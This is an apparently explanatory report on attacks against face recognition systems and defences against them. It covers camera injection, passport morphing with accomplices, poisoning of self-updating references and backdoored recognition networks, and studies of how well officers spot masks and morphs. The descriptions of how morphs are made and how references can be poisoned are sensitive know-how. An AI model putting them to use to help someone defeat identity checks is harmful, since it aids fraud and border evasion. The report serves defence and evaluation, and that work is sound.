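The mix of devices may also have made the task easier. Of the 234 sessions on Linux computers, 225 were attacks. The models used only the camera's responses, but these vary with the operating system, so the models may have partly learned to recognise Linux. An attacker can also avoid using a virtual camera by inserting the picture further along the channel.

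### Challenges and detection of altered media

Unpredictable challenges work better against recordings than against live face swaps, which copy the attacker's movements. *A-Live* (Gharib, Burns and Zizi, 2026) mentions an earlier method that compares the movement of the face on video with readings from the phone's motion sensors. An injected recording would probably not match the readings. A face swap made from live video on the same phone might match them, and an attacker with full control of the phone might be able to falsify them.

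Gharib and colleagues' own method uses only the phone's motion sensors to detect the tiny involuntary movements of a human hand. They report an accuracy above 99.5% in distinguishing people from automated devices and a robotic platform. All three work for Aerendir Mobile, which developed the method. The method could expose a script that runs thousands of fake checks without anyone holding a phone. But it could miss a fraudster who holds the phone while injecting a deepfake, because the sensors would still record the movements of a human hand.

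Software can also examine the picture for signs of alteration. Tremoço and colleagues' 2025 competition had a separate track for detectors of adversarial images. The best entry overall missed 0.19% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 3.47% of the unaltered ones. Another team's detector wrongly flagged only 0.43% but missed 8.73%. One entry flagged no pictures, so it raised no false alarms but missed every attack.

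Teams trained their detectors on ten kinds of alteration, and the organisers tested them on four, three of which were new. The grid of black lines was the hardest to detect. One detector had an AUC of 0.99 overall but only 0.77 on the grid, probably because nothing in its training data resembled the grid. None of the four test attacks was a deepfake or used a trained generator like AdvFaces, so a service could not rely on these error rates for those kinds of attack.

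### Testing standards

The European standards body CEN (2024) published CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification for testing injection attack detection, on 27 November 2024. It distinguishes defences against the injection method, such as virtual camera detection, from defences against the false data injected (the "injection attack instrument"), such as deepfake detection. Laboratories also test whether the product accepts legitimate users.

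The specification covers only injection, so a buyer needs separate evidence that a product can detect masks and replays. It also excludes evaluating cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, the protected chips that can hold signing keys, so a product could do well in the test even if it protected its keys badly. Fakes that a product rejects only for poor picture quality are also out of scope, presumably so that vendors cannot claim credit for rejecting a blurred deepfake.

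Laboratories have begun to offer the test commercially. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that iBeta began offering it in June 2026, with tests up to Level 3 on several platforms. It also says the international equivalent, ISO/IEC 25456, is planned for publication in 2027.

ISO assigned that project to a joint group of biometrics and information security specialists because injection involves both fields, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. The group circulated its first working draft in April 2025 (ISO, 2025). ISO lists the project as a working draft that will define injection attacks and give guidance on detecting them, reducing the risk and planning tests. According to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization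 developments*, the new standard builds on the European one and will probably grade attacks by difficulty.

A second project, ISO/IEC 26655, covers how to test and report deepfake detection in biometric systems. ISO lists it as an approved work item, a stage before a working draft. Until ISO publishes these standards, a vendor that claims to meet either one can only be referring to a draft.

### How common injection attacks are

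Injection attacks happen outside the laboratory. BSI, the British standards body, says that news reports and research already contain several examples. According to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta, the director of CLR Labs, thinks attackers try to bypass the best liveness detection because it easily recognises a fake shown on a screen. Detection may be that easy for the best products, but most passive systems in the RIVR test missed too many attacks, so many attackers could still succeed with a screen.

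About 9% of the sessions in Kurmankhojayev and colleagues' data are attacks, but this is not an estimate of how often real users attack a service, because the researchers assembled the data to train a detector. They appear to have chosen how many genuine sessions to include, since the total is a round 30,000. The data show that attackers, or people imitating them for the study, can use virtual cameras on phones. More than 1,000 of the attack sessions ran on Android and 155 on iOS.

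Biometric Update also repeats an industry forecast of more than 4 billion injection attacks by 2028. The forecast includes replays, programs that imitate a phone, and manipulation of the interfaces between programs. One automated attacker can make thousands of attempts, so even an accurate total would be a poor measure of how many people attack these systems or how often they succeed.

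## Altered enrolment photographs and tampered reference data

An attacker who has corrupted the stored reference can arrive at the camera with an ordinary face and no artefact. Someone, possibly an accomplice, still has to take part in the attack, but does so earlier.

### A planted record at the border

Deb and colleagues illustrate this with US Customs and Border Protection, which processes more than a million arriving travellers a day. In their example, a terrorist on a watch list enrols an adversarial image in the gallery before travelling. At the border, the system matches his unaltered face to a known, harmless person or to a fake identity he enrolled earlier.

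The example omits what happens to the watch-list entry. Agencies usually supply watch-list photographs themselves, so the traveller can rarely choose or alter his own. He has to control another record, and his genuine photograph stays on the list.

Suppose his live face scores 0.62 against the watch-list photograph and 0.45 against the planted record, with a match threshold of 0.28. What the operator sees depends on how the software searches and ranks the records:

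| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| Reports every record above the threshold | Both records |
| Reports only the best match | The watch-list photograph |
| Reports the ten best matches | Both records, unless ten others score higher |
| Searches the watch list separately | The watch-list photograph |

The planted record hides the traveller only if the software reports a single best match and the planted record outscores the genuine photograph. An altered picture of somebody else would rarely score that high. The impersonation images in *AdvFaces* reached even the 0.28 threshold in only about a quarter of comparisons on ArcFace. An ordinary photograph of the traveller, enrolled under a false name, might score high enough without adversarial changes.

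Raising the threshold does not help if investigators always look at a fixed number of candidates. In a conference question log from NIST (2022), Patrick Grother of NIST explains that these investigators can set the threshold to zero.

The attack makes more sense in verification. An accomplice could apply for a passport with a picture of their own face, altered so that a network matches it to the attacker. Staff at the passport office would see the accomplice in the picture, and the gate would later compare the picture with the attacker's live face. But an officer who opened the passport would also see the accomplice. If the accomplice had to submit a print, printing and scanning might destroy the alteration.

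Deb and colleagues compared altered fresh pictures with unaltered enrolled ones, not the reverse. But cosine similarity gives the same score whichever of the two pictures is altered, so their impersonation rates are a reasonable first guess for an altered digital enrolment photograph.

A traveller could also try evasion by submitting an altered picture of himself with a visa application. If an agency later copied that picture onto a watch list, his real face might fail to match it. This approach is more promising than impersonation because evasion worked much more often, but he would have to prepare before the agency took an interest in him, and it would only work if the agency had no other photograph of him.

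### How two people come to share a passport

A morph solves the accomplice's main problem because it resembles both people, to an officer as well as to the software. *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced the idea with a story about a wanted criminal who sees an advertisement for cheap flights but would be arrested if he used his own passport, so he calls a good friend.

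The two people in a morph first need to look reasonably alike. Ngan and Grother (2025) note in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that a morph is most effective when either person could plausibly claim that it shows them alone. Software can blend any two faces, but an alert official would probably notice a poor likeness if the two people differed in sex, age or race.

The older way to make a morph starts with landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. Software moves each landmark to a position between its places in the two photographs, stretches the rest of each face to fit, and blends the colours:

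morph = (1 − α) × face A + α × face B

With α at 0.5, both people contribute equally. A point on the cheek with a brightness of 150 in one aligned photograph and 90 in the other has a brightness of 120 in the morph. Blending can leave odd textures around the irises, nostrils and lips where the two faces do not quite line up. Newer methods use generative models, which can produce an in-between face without those flaws. Ngan and Grother say that morphing tools are widely available and need little technical skill.

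Geometry suggests why a matcher accepts the morph. If the embeddings of two unrelated people are at right angles, their similarity is 0, and an embedding exactly halfway between them has a similarity of about 0.71 to each, far above a threshold of 0.28. Real morphs do not land exactly halfway, and new photographs of either person vary, so the scores are usually lower, but they can still exceed the threshold.

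The accomplice then applies for a passport under their own name. Ngan's *Updates on Face Morphing* (2024) describes a US process in which applicants could mail a print two inches square to the passport office, where staff scanned and examined it. According to *Morphing Attack Potential* (2022), applicants in most European countries also brought their own printed photographs. If the staff accept the picture, the office issues a genuine passport with the morph on its chip, so inspecting the document for forgery will find nothing wrong.

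The attacker can now take the passport to a border gate, which compares his live face with the morph. A check of the name and passport number returns the accomplice's record. At the gate he looks and acts like any other traveller. Watch-list software that searches for his live face could still find him, because the morph does not change any picture the police hold.

The accomplice takes a risk by submitting the photograph, but the University of Reading's *The Morphing Attack* points out that they have plausible deniability. The picture looks like them, and if somebody else uses the passport, they can say they lost it.

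A country that photographs its own passport applicants securely still has to admit travellers with passports from countries that do not, so a weakness at one passport office affects every border that accepts its passports.

### Measuring whether a morph works

A morph that matches only one of its two contributors is no use as a shared passport. Researchers therefore use the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR), which in its basic form is the share of morphs for which every contributor scores above the threshold:

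MMPMR = morphs whose lowest contributor score exceeds the threshold / all morphs tested

Suppose one contributor scores 0.41 against a morph and the other scores 0.36. Both scores exceed the match threshold of 0.28, so the morph succeeds. A morph with scores of 0.55 and 0.24 fails, although its average is higher, because only one contributor could use the passport.

If a third morph scores 0.33 and 0.31 and a fourth scores 0.47 and 0.29, three of the four succeed and the MMPMR is 75%. With the threshold raised to 0.35, only the first morph succeeds and the MMPMR falls to 25%. The gate would also refuse more honest travellers, particularly those whose passport photographs are several years old.

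A morph's measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. *Face Image Morphing* (Busch, 2023) cites a 2017 criterion that counts a morph as successful if it matches at least one new picture of each contributor. This suits a gate that takes several pictures and accepts any match, but it will give a higher success rate than a single comparison.

A newer measure, the morphing attack potential, covers both repeated attempts and different recognition systems. It tabulates how many attempts succeed on how many systems, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. A morph that usually works on five systems is more dangerous than one that worked once on only one of them, since the attacker may not know which system a border uses. The measure is part of ISO/IEC 20059:2025, a standard for testing resistance to morphs.

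More accurate matchers have not made morphs much less effective, and Busch reports that accurate systems are more vulnerable. A good matcher has to recognise a traveller who has aged, gained weight or stood in poor light, so it tolerates differences between two pictures of one person, and this tolerance also helps a morph to match. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that five leading developers had greatly reduced their ordinary matching errors over seven years but had improved little or not at all at resisting morphs. NIST hopes that work on telling twins apart will help, because a network that can separate two nearly identical people should also detect that a face is only partly the right person's.

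### Detecting a morph from one picture or two

When someone first applies for a passport, the office may have only the submitted photograph, which a single-image detector checks for traces of blending. At a border gate, the system also has a live picture of the traveller, and a differential detector can compare it with the passport photograph.

In August 2025, NIST summarised the best results for each:

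| Check | Morphs detected |
|---|---|
| One image, made with software that the detector was trained on | Up to 100%, with 1% of genuine pictures flagged |
| One image, made with unfamiliar software | Can fall well below 40% |
| Suspect image and a trusted image | 72% to 90%, depending on the morphing software |

The single-image detectors learn the marks that particular tools leave behind, so they can fail when an attacker uses a different tool, just as some PAD systems fail on unfamiliar masks. Differential detectors are more consistent because they mainly compare identities and usually build on face recognition technology.

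Results for differential detection have probably improved. In November 2024, Ngan showed a detector that missed 36% of morphs when set to flag 1% of genuine pictures. Biometric Update's report of her May 2026 talk describes a leading detector that misses about 28% at the same setting. These two examples may not come from the same set of morphs. In 2024 Ngan recommended silent pilots, in which the detector runs without affecting travellers and staff investigate its alarms afterwards. In 2026 she still suggested running detection behind the scenes.

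Even a 1% false detection rate would be hard for a busy office to manage. If 20,000 people apply in a day, the detector will flag about 200 honest applicants. If reviewers can handle only 60 cases a day, the rate must be cut to 0.3%, and at that setting the detector will miss more morphs. The summary table in NIST's *FATE MORPH* evaluation, last updated in January 2026, uses the 0.3% rate. NIST calls the share of morphs missed the morphing attack classification error rate (MACER), and the share of genuine pictures flagged the bona fide sample classification error rate (BSCER).

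At a gate, false alarms from the morph detector add to those from the matcher. Ngan and Grother suggest that an operator could compensate by making the matcher slightly less strict, and accept that it might let in more impostors. Morphs would also pass more easily, because both contributors would have a lower threshold to meet. The operator would have to check that the detector caught more morphs than the relaxed matcher let through.

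They also suggest that gates could skip morph detection for passports from countries that photograph applicants in person. That would reduce false alarms, but checking the date of issue too would be safer. A country may have introduced live photographs only recently, and a ten-year passport issued before then, with a morph on its chip, could still be valid.

Another method, called demorphing, tries to recover the other person's face from the morph. If a morph is an equal blend of two aligned faces, subtracting the live face from twice the morph gives the other face. The point on the cheek with a brightness of 120 in the morph and 90 on the traveller gives 2 × 120 − 90 = 150, which is the accomplice's value. For an honest traveller, the calculation should return roughly the traveller's own face. Real morphs and photographs do not line up this neatly, so researchers train networks to do the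 reconstruction. NIST has added a demorphing track to its evaluation.

Detectors built for digital blends may miss blends made optically, and several failed to detect those that Fitzsimmons and Czajka created with reflected images.

### From an alarm to proof

Human examiners also miss many morphs, so Ngan and Grother recommend combining examiners' judgement with other evidence. An officer can look for a scar, a mole or an ear shape that appears in only one of the pictures. If the applicant sent a digital file, its metadata may include the morphing program's name, although a careful attacker would remove it.

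At a border, the officer can take a new, high-quality photograph of the traveller and compare it with both the passport picture and the one from the gate. The two pictures taken that day should match best. The passport picture should score somewhat lower because of its age, but still within the usual range for two photographs of the same person. If it scores far below that range and the passport is only two years old, the officer has good reason to suspect a morph, although surgery, injury or a poor original photograph could also explain it.

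Fingerprints can provide stronger evidence. Some passports store them on the chip, and offices often collect them in person. Prints collected this way belong to the accomplice, so the attacker's will not match.

### Known cases

In 2018, the German activist group Peng! obtained a genuine passport with a photograph that blended the faces of one of its members and a senior EU official, as *Signal-level Fusion for Indexing and Retrieval of Facial Biometric Data* (2021) describes. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, in *A Methodology for Detecting Face Morphing Using One-to-Many Face Recognition Algorithms*, identify the official as Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. The case showed that a passport office could accept a morph, but nobody tested whether Mogherini could travel on the passport.

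Criminals in Slovenia carried out the whole attack. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka cite a presentation by Matjaž Torkar, deputy commander of Ljubljana's airport police station, who reported more than 40 cases since 2020. According to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022), police discovered the first cases when they caught several passengers on one flight. The passengers had already passed through automated gates, and a Polish border guard caught one of them. The travellers wanted to claim refugee status in Canada and had paid €15,000 to €30,000.

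In NIST's question log, Torkar explains that the group already had clients who wanted to travel and looked for Slovenian citizens who resembled them to act as accomplices. Investigators later read the fingerprints from the chips of two passports and found that they matched the real owner, which helped with the prosecution.

Busch (2022), in *Face Image Morphing*, describes the applicants as Albanian citizens applying for Slovenian passports, whereas Torkar says the document owners were Slovenian. Torkar's account is more reliable because he worked on the cases. It also fits better with how the attack works, since the applicant normally has to be entitled to the passport.

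Estimates of the number of morphing cases vary widely. iMARS, an EU research project, surveyed 20 agencies in 19 countries, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*. About half had never found a morph, and the others had found one to five each, mostly through human checks, for a total of no more than about 50. Science Norway, a news outlet, reports that border inspectors around Europe had found more than 1,000. The survey covered few agencies and the news report may cover a longer period, but these differences seem too small to explain the gap.

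Neither number measures how many morphs are in use, which Ngan and Grother say is unknown and would be hard to estimate without automated detection. They add that the known cases were discovered through traditional border and immigration work, so undetected morphs are not counted.

*Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, by Prince of the Australian Department of Home Affairs, describes suspected morphs in applications for permission to travel made through a phone app. In some applications, the inner part of the traveller's face seemed to have been merged into the head of the same man in a yellow shirt. Prince says the department could not confirm the morphing. These pictures replaced the live capture, whereas the Slovenian group altered the stored reference.

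### References that update themselves

Some recognition systems update a person's reference after a successful match, so that they keep working as the person ages or grows a beard. An attacker can exploit this if the system accepts a face partway between the owner's and the attacker's. The system then adds some of the attacker's features to the reference, and repeated updates can change the reference enough for the attacker's real face to match.

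A made-up example with two numbers per face shows how this could happen. The owner's reference is (1, 0) and the attacker's face gives (0, 1), so their similarity is 0. The attacker presents an in-between face, (0.6, 0.8), which scores 0.6 against the reference and passes a threshold of 0.28. The system then updates the reference:

new reference = 0.8 × old reference + 0.2 × accepted capture

| Accepted captures | Reference | Attacker's score | Owner's score |
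|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.92, 0.16) | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 2 | (0.856, 0.288) | 0.32 | 0.95 |

After two updates, the attacker's ordinary face passes. The owner's face still matches almost perfectly, so the owner has no reason to complain. If each accepted capture counted for 5% instead of 20%, the attacker would need eight updates.

The attacker needs repeated access to the device and a way to present it with an in-between face, but does not need access to the network or the stored reference. The face could be shown to the camera as an artefact, which PAD might detect, or injected as an image. The attacker must do this several times in preparation, perhaps while nobody is watching, and only the final visit requires nothing unusual.

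A good defence is to update the reference only after a stronger check, such as a passcode, and to apply PAD before every update. The system could also require a higher score for updating than for matching. In the example, an update threshold of 0.7 would reject the in-between face. The attacker could still get around this threshold by starting with a face closer to the owner's and moving more gradually, so the operator should limit how often updates happen. Keeping the original enrolment picture lets staff undo the changes.

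### Hidden changes to the recognition model

An attacker can also corrupt the network that compares the photographs, without altering any photograph. In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes the network so that it works normally for almost everyone but gives the wrong answer in a case they have chosen. This attacks the feature extractor, the third of the eight points on Ratha's map.

An attacker could corrupt the training data by adding pictures of many people wearing the same uncommon glasses, all labelled as the target. The network may learn to associate the glasses with the target, whoever wears them. Because the attacker changes the network to fit the glasses, they can look quite ordinary, unlike Sharif's glasses, which need a pattern that exploits a network nobody has tampered with.

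An attacker who can edit the trained network may not need a trigger. They could change its parameters so that two particular people receive similar embeddings. Either person could then pass as the other with a bare face, while results for everyone else would stay almost the same.

A routine accuracy test would probably miss both changes. It might compare millions of pairs of photographs, but if none includes the glasses or the two chosen people, the backdoor has no effect on the results. The access is difficult to get, though, because the attacker would have to work for the developer, break into its systems, or corrupt data or a ready-made network that the developer downloads.

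| Attack | Access needed beforehand | What the attacker does at the final check |
|---|---|---|
| Morphed enrolment photograph | An accomplice who can apply for the document | Shows an ordinary face |
| Corrupted self-updating reference | Repeated use of the device with an artefact or injected images | Shows an ordinary face |
| Backdoor with a trigger | The training data or the network | Wears or shows the trigger |
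| Backdoor for chosen people | Usually the network itself | Shows an ordinary face |

Developers can record where their training data came from and sign the finished network so that operators can detect later changes to it. A signature does not reveal a backdoor that entered during training. For important decisions, an operator could compare the results with those of a second network from an unrelated developer, which is unlikely to contain the same backdoor.

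### Securing enrolment

Ngan and Grother consider it most effective to keep morphs from entering the system. If a trained official photographs each applicant in person, the applicant has no opportunity to submit a morph. Ngan reported in 2024 that Norway and Sweden already did this and that Germany would begin in 2025.

Under the German rules, applicants can have their picture taken at the passport office or by a photographer who submits it digitally, according to Biometric Update's *Germany bans passport photo morphing to prevent biometric spoofs at border checks*. Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* reports that Germany had also installed capture kiosks with PAD in municipal offices by October 2025.

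In-person capture can mean a long journey for people who live far from an office. Ngan and Grother suggest letting trained and vetted photographers work in places such as post offices and send the pictures directly to the issuing agency. An unattended photo booth can also send pictures directly, with cryptographic protection against tampering, but the booth needs PAD because an applicant could hold up a tablet showing a morph. Both options deserve less trust than an official who watches the applicant, though an official can still make mistakes or take a bribe.

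Offices that still accept applicants' own photographs can search each one against earlier pictures. In a normal renewal, the applicant's previous photographs should come first with very high scores. If the new photograph is a morph, those scores should be lower but still high, and if the office also holds pictures of the other person in the morph, that person may appear near the top. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka built a detector on this idea by training a small network on the two highest scores from each search. In a renewal test, it raised fewer false alarms than conventional differential detectors.

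The search works less well for a first application. A new, honest applicant should produce no strong match, so a fairly strong match to someone else's picture is suspicious. But the search can't find either contributor if the office holds no picture of them. That would be a serious limitation in cases like Slovenia's, where the client was a foreigner and the citizen might not have applied before.

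Relatives cause false alarms because matchers confuse twins and many other family members. Twins, triplets and other multiple births made up about 3% of US births in 2022, according to slides from NIST. An honest applicant can also score lower because the earlier photograph is nearly ten years old. The office therefore has to set its thresholds using its own photographs and give staff a way to resolve the alarms.

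Ngan and Grother recommend combining a duplicate search, a comparison with each of the applicant's earlier photographs, and both single-image and differential morph detection. If all of these checks point to a morph, the office can reject the picture, keep it as evidence and ask the applicant to come in to be photographed again. This takes some of an innocent applicant's time, but it ensures that an accomplice's new photograph shows only their own face.

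The same checks can help with references already in the system. An office could run new detectors over old passport photographs as the technology improves, starting with those that applicants supplied. Each in-person renewal also provides a trusted picture to compare with the old one. A suspicious result would come too late to stop earlier journeys, but the office could cancel the passport and border agencies could review who had used it.

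## What human operators notice

Many attacks on face recognition leave something visible, such as a mask, an odd pair of glasses or a passport photograph that does not quite look like the traveller. To stop an attack, an operator may have to notice an artefact on a face, judge whether a person matches a photograph, or recognise that someone has altered the photograph, and then has to decide to intervene. Researchers have mostly tested these tasks separately, and people who do one well are not always good at the others.

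### Realistic masks

In 2010, a young Asian man boarded a flight from Hong Kong to Vancouver wearing a silicone mask that made him look like an elderly white man. He was using a stolen passport and had passed several identity checks at Hong Kong airport, according to *Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 2020). He took the mask off during the flight, and another passenger told the crew.

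The man passed the checks, but his change from one face to another gave him away, and nobody at a passport desk had a chance to see that change. The case does not prove that the airport staff saw nothing odd, since someone may have had doubts but let him through. Robertson and colleagues retell the story from other accounts and do not report what the staff remembered.

*Hyper-realistic face masks* (Sanders, Ueda and colleagues, 2017) tested how easily people notice realistic silicone masks. The researchers first placed one photograph of a person wearing such a mask among 19 photographs of real faces. Sixty people in York and 60 in Kyoto estimated the age of each face and rated how trustworthy, dominant and attractive it looked, so they had to pay attention to every one. When then asked what they thought of the faces and whether any seemed unusual, nobody mentioned a mask.

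The researchers then told participants that half of them had seen a mask. Only 22% of the York group and 33% of the Kyoto group guessed that they had. Finally, the researchers revealed that there was a mask and showed all 20 pictures again. In York, 70% of participants picked it out, but they also picked an average of 2.5 real faces. In Kyoto, fewer than half found it.

Robertson and colleagues ran a test that was much more like a border check. At the London Science Museum, 54 visitors acted as passport officers and examined a traveller who sat two metres away in a silicone mask. They could look at him for as long as they liked, and he stayed in view while they answered all the questions.

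About half of the visitors had a passport showing a different man who resembled the mask, and 8% of them, or roughly two people, accepted it. The rest had a passport showing the traveller wearing the mask, and 82% of them accepted it. Few visitors would therefore have stopped the traveller when his mask was a good likeness of the photograph.

When the researchers asked whether there was any other reason to refuse him entry, 13% of the visitors mentioned a mask. Of the rest, 11% then ticked "disguise" on a list of possible problems, bringing the total to 12 of the 54 visitors. However, a table in the paper gives the share who ticked "disguise" as 36%, with no explanation of the difference. The ticks are weak evidence because the list seems to have made visitors more suspicious in general. On the same list, 55% wanted to search the traveller's luggage for drugs and 66% doubted that he had been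 on a business trip.

At the end, the researchers told the visitors that the traveller wore a mask half of the time and asked whether he was wearing one now. This time 90% said yes. Because the traveller wore the mask all evening, the researchers could not measure how many people would also have said yes to his real face, so the result does not show that a warned officer catches 90% of masks.

Most people who looked straight at a good silicone mask did not report it, although the museum visitors were not border staff and saw only one mask. Sharif and colleagues were therefore too sweeping when they wrote in 2016 that impersonation with masks is conspicuous. They were referring to 3D-printed masks and face pictures from social networks, and they may well be right about those.

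### Seeing something and saying so

A person may notice a mask and not mention it. Sanders and colleagues tested this by stopping 407 passers-by on university campuses in York and Kyoto and asking each to rate a man sitting on a bench 5 or 20 metres away. He wore a silicone mask, a party mask (plain green or shaped like a butterfly) or no mask. The passers-by then turned away and answered three questions.

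| What the man wore | Mentioned a mask when asked their opinion of him | Mentioned a mask when asked if anything was unusual | Chose "mask" when told there might be one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party mask, 5 metres away | 49.2% | 67.2% | 95.0% |
| Party mask, 20 metres away | 42.1% | 82.3% | 97.9% |
| Silicone mask, both distances | 1.3% | 3.1% | 42.5% |
| No mask, both distances | 0% | 0% | 8.6% |

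More than half of the people who had just looked at a man in a party mask did not mention the mask when asked what they thought of him. They almost certainly noticed it, since nearly all of them chose "mask" when the researchers raised the possibility. Some probably thought it too obvious to mention. The researchers also counted only answers that contained the word "mask", so they would have excluded a remark about a strange green face.

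Some people who saw the silicone mask must also have noticed a clue that they did not volunteer. Viewers reported a mask far more often when asked directly than when asked the open question, and five times as often for the silicone mask as for a real face. The silicone mask still fooled most of them, and even when asked directly they did not come close to the near-perfect results for party masks.

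This matters at a gate because nobody asks the officer directly whether each traveller is wearing a mask. Officers have a clearer duty to speak up than passers-by, but also more reason to hesitate. A traveller with scars, recent surgery or an unusual skin condition might look as if they were wearing a mask, and accusing them would be humiliating. Sanders and colleagues suggest unwillingness to confront the wearer as one possible explanation for incidents like the Hong Kong flight.

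Criminals have also used masks in places other than airports. Sanders and colleagues describe a white man who robbed several American banks while wearing a mask of a black man. Six of seven tellers later identified an innocent black man as the robber from a set of photographs. The tellers had not noticed that the robber's face was false.

### Matching a traveller to a photograph

An operator can stop an impostor without understanding how the attack works. In the 2016 experiments with printed glasses, the recognition network misidentified a male researcher as the actor Milla Jovovich in most images. An officer comparing him with her passport photo would see that they were different people and turn him away. Most impostors are harder to spot because they can choose a victim who looks like them.

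White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, measured how accurately passport officers match a live person to a photograph. Thirty officers at the Sydney passport office compared students in front of them with photographs shown on a laptop for up to ten seconds. About half of the photographs showed the student at the desk, and the rest showed a different student who looked similar. The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the false ones.

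A real check could easily be harder. The photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers had to choose each lookalike from a varied group of 17 students of the same sex. A criminal with many stolen passports would have more choice, and could change their hair or grow a beard to match the photograph. But signs of nerves might help officers at a real desk, and they were missing here because the students did not know whether their card was valid.

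The passport officers had served for more than eight years on average, but those with long service did not do measurably better than recent recruits. Nearly all had taken a course that taught them to compare faces feature by feature, yet they scored 79% on a standard test of face matching, while the general population averages 81%. White and colleagues point out that passport officers rarely learn whether a decision was right, so they have little chance to improve with practice.

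Two years later, the researchers asked 27 officers and 38 students to compare pairs of photographs, some from passports and driving licences. Together, the two groups correctly judged 71% of the pairs that showed one person and 89% of the pairs that showed two. The officers took longer than the students but were not significantly more accurate overall.

Individuals differed much more than the two groups did. Some people made no mistakes, while others scored below 70% on tests where guessing would give 50%. White and colleagues therefore recommend choosing staff for their natural ability at the task. That should help against an impostor with someone else's passport, but may not help against masks. In the museum experiment, the people who noticed the mask or ticked "disguise" had averaged 83% on the same standard matching test, and those who did neither had averaged 81%, a difference that could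 easily be chance.

Operators of identification systems have a harder version of the task, because the software has already picked the faces most like the person being identified. According to *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, untrained people made mistakes on more than half of the candidate lists that a commercial product produced from real passport photographs. Passport officers who checked an average of 60 such lists a day did no better than students.

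### Recognising a morph

An officer who struggles to tell two similar people apart will also struggle to reject a morph, which blends their faces. In *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017) showed 28 people pairs of pictures, one of each pair in a passport frame, and asked whether both showed the same person. The participants accepted 68% of morphs that blended the right face and a wrong one equally, but only 8% of unaltered photographs of the wrong person.

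The researchers then warned another 42 people about morphs, showed them examples and added "morph" as a possible answer. Acceptance of the equal blends fell to 21%. Individuals recognised between 14% and 100% of these blends. People who were better at seeing that two ordinary photographs showed different people also tended to be better at spotting morphs, though the link was modest. The ability to recognise two photographs of the same person showed no such link.

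This training seemed to work, but it used morphs with visible flaws. Participants had instructions to look for the ghostly outline of another face, which a careful attacker would remove. Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019), in *Face morphing attacks*, repeated the training with retouched morphs. Half of their 80 participants practised on 20 pairs of pictures and were shown the right answer after each pair. They chose the morph 51% of the time, no better than guessing, and their results on a later test did not improve.

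In another of Kramer's experiments, 40 people looked at one picture at a time and said whether it was a morph. Those who had first read some tips flagged 59% of the morphs, compared with 50% for those who had not. But they also flagged 45% of the ordinary photographs, compared with 43%. To separate a real improvement from a greater readiness to say "morph", psychologists use a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

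d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of attacks that a person flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine cases they flag. The function z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Someone who flags 84% of morphs and 16% of genuine photographs has a d′ of about 2. Someone who flags 84% of both has a d′ of 0, because they flag most photographs but cannot tell the two kinds apart.

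For the people who read the tips, the formula gives a d′ of 0.23 − (−0.13) = 0.36, close to the average of 0.38 that Kramer and colleagues calculated from individual scores. The group without tips averaged 0.22, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In earlier work by Robertson's team with the flawed morphs, tips and practice had raised d′ from below 1 to above 2.3. That training taught people to find particular mistakes in the pictures, so it helped little with morphs that no longer had them.

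Kramer and colleagues also tested morphs face to face. Students approached 1,410 people on a university campus, showed each person one passport-sized picture and asked, "Is the image a photo of me?" People accepted 83% of the genuine photographs, 49% of the morphs and 16% of the photographs of someone else. In the museum experiment, 82% accepted the masked traveller with a matching photograph, almost the same as the 83% for genuine photographs here, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

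The researchers asked whether there was any reason not to accept the picture as an identity photograph. Of the 470 people who had seen a morph, only 15 mentioned computer editing or something like it, and another 14 said vaguely that the face or hair looked odd. After reading the tips, 64% of the people who had seen a morph said it was one, but so did 36% of those who had seen a genuine photograph.

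The average acceptance rate was 49%, but rates for individual students' morphs ranged from 0% to 100%. In 18 of the 19 pairs of students who shared a morph, people accepted it more often from one student than from the other. The average may understate the danger from an attacker who makes a morph with each of several accomplices and uses the one that looks most like both people in it.

*Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of professionals. Its participants were border guards, passport and visa staff, document examiners and forensic experts from more than 40 countries. In one experiment, 469 of them compared a suspect picture with a trusted photograph from an automated border gate. In the other, 410 judged a picture on its own, as a passport office might have to. Two specialists had retouched the morphs,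 and some of the pictures had also been printed and scanned, which hides small flaws.

Godage and colleagues conclude that experienced observers missed many morphs and were less accurate than the four automatic detectors in the same study. This fits an earlier result, which Kramer and colleagues cite, that border guards were no better at detecting morphs than university students and employees. The detectors' advantage may not hold for morphs made with unfamiliar software.

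Experience with morphs may be more useful than experience with documents. In *3D Face Morphing Attacks* (2022), 36 people judged flat and three-dimensional pictures of faces. Those with advanced experience of morphing were the most accurate, while those with basic experience did about as well as those with none. The groups were small, and people who already work on morphs may have been good at the task to begin with.

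### Adversarial glasses and altered pictures

The researchers who made the 2016 printed glasses later tested how people judge adversarial frames, including newer ones designed by a generative model. They showed each of 301 people in the United States pictures of 15 ordinary frames and 15 adversarial ones, all the same shape, and asked whether each design was real or came from an algorithm.

| Design | Judged to be real |
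|---|---|
| Ordinary glasses | 61% |
| New adversarial frames, made to be worn | 45% |
| Frames made with the 2016 method, to be worn | 34% |

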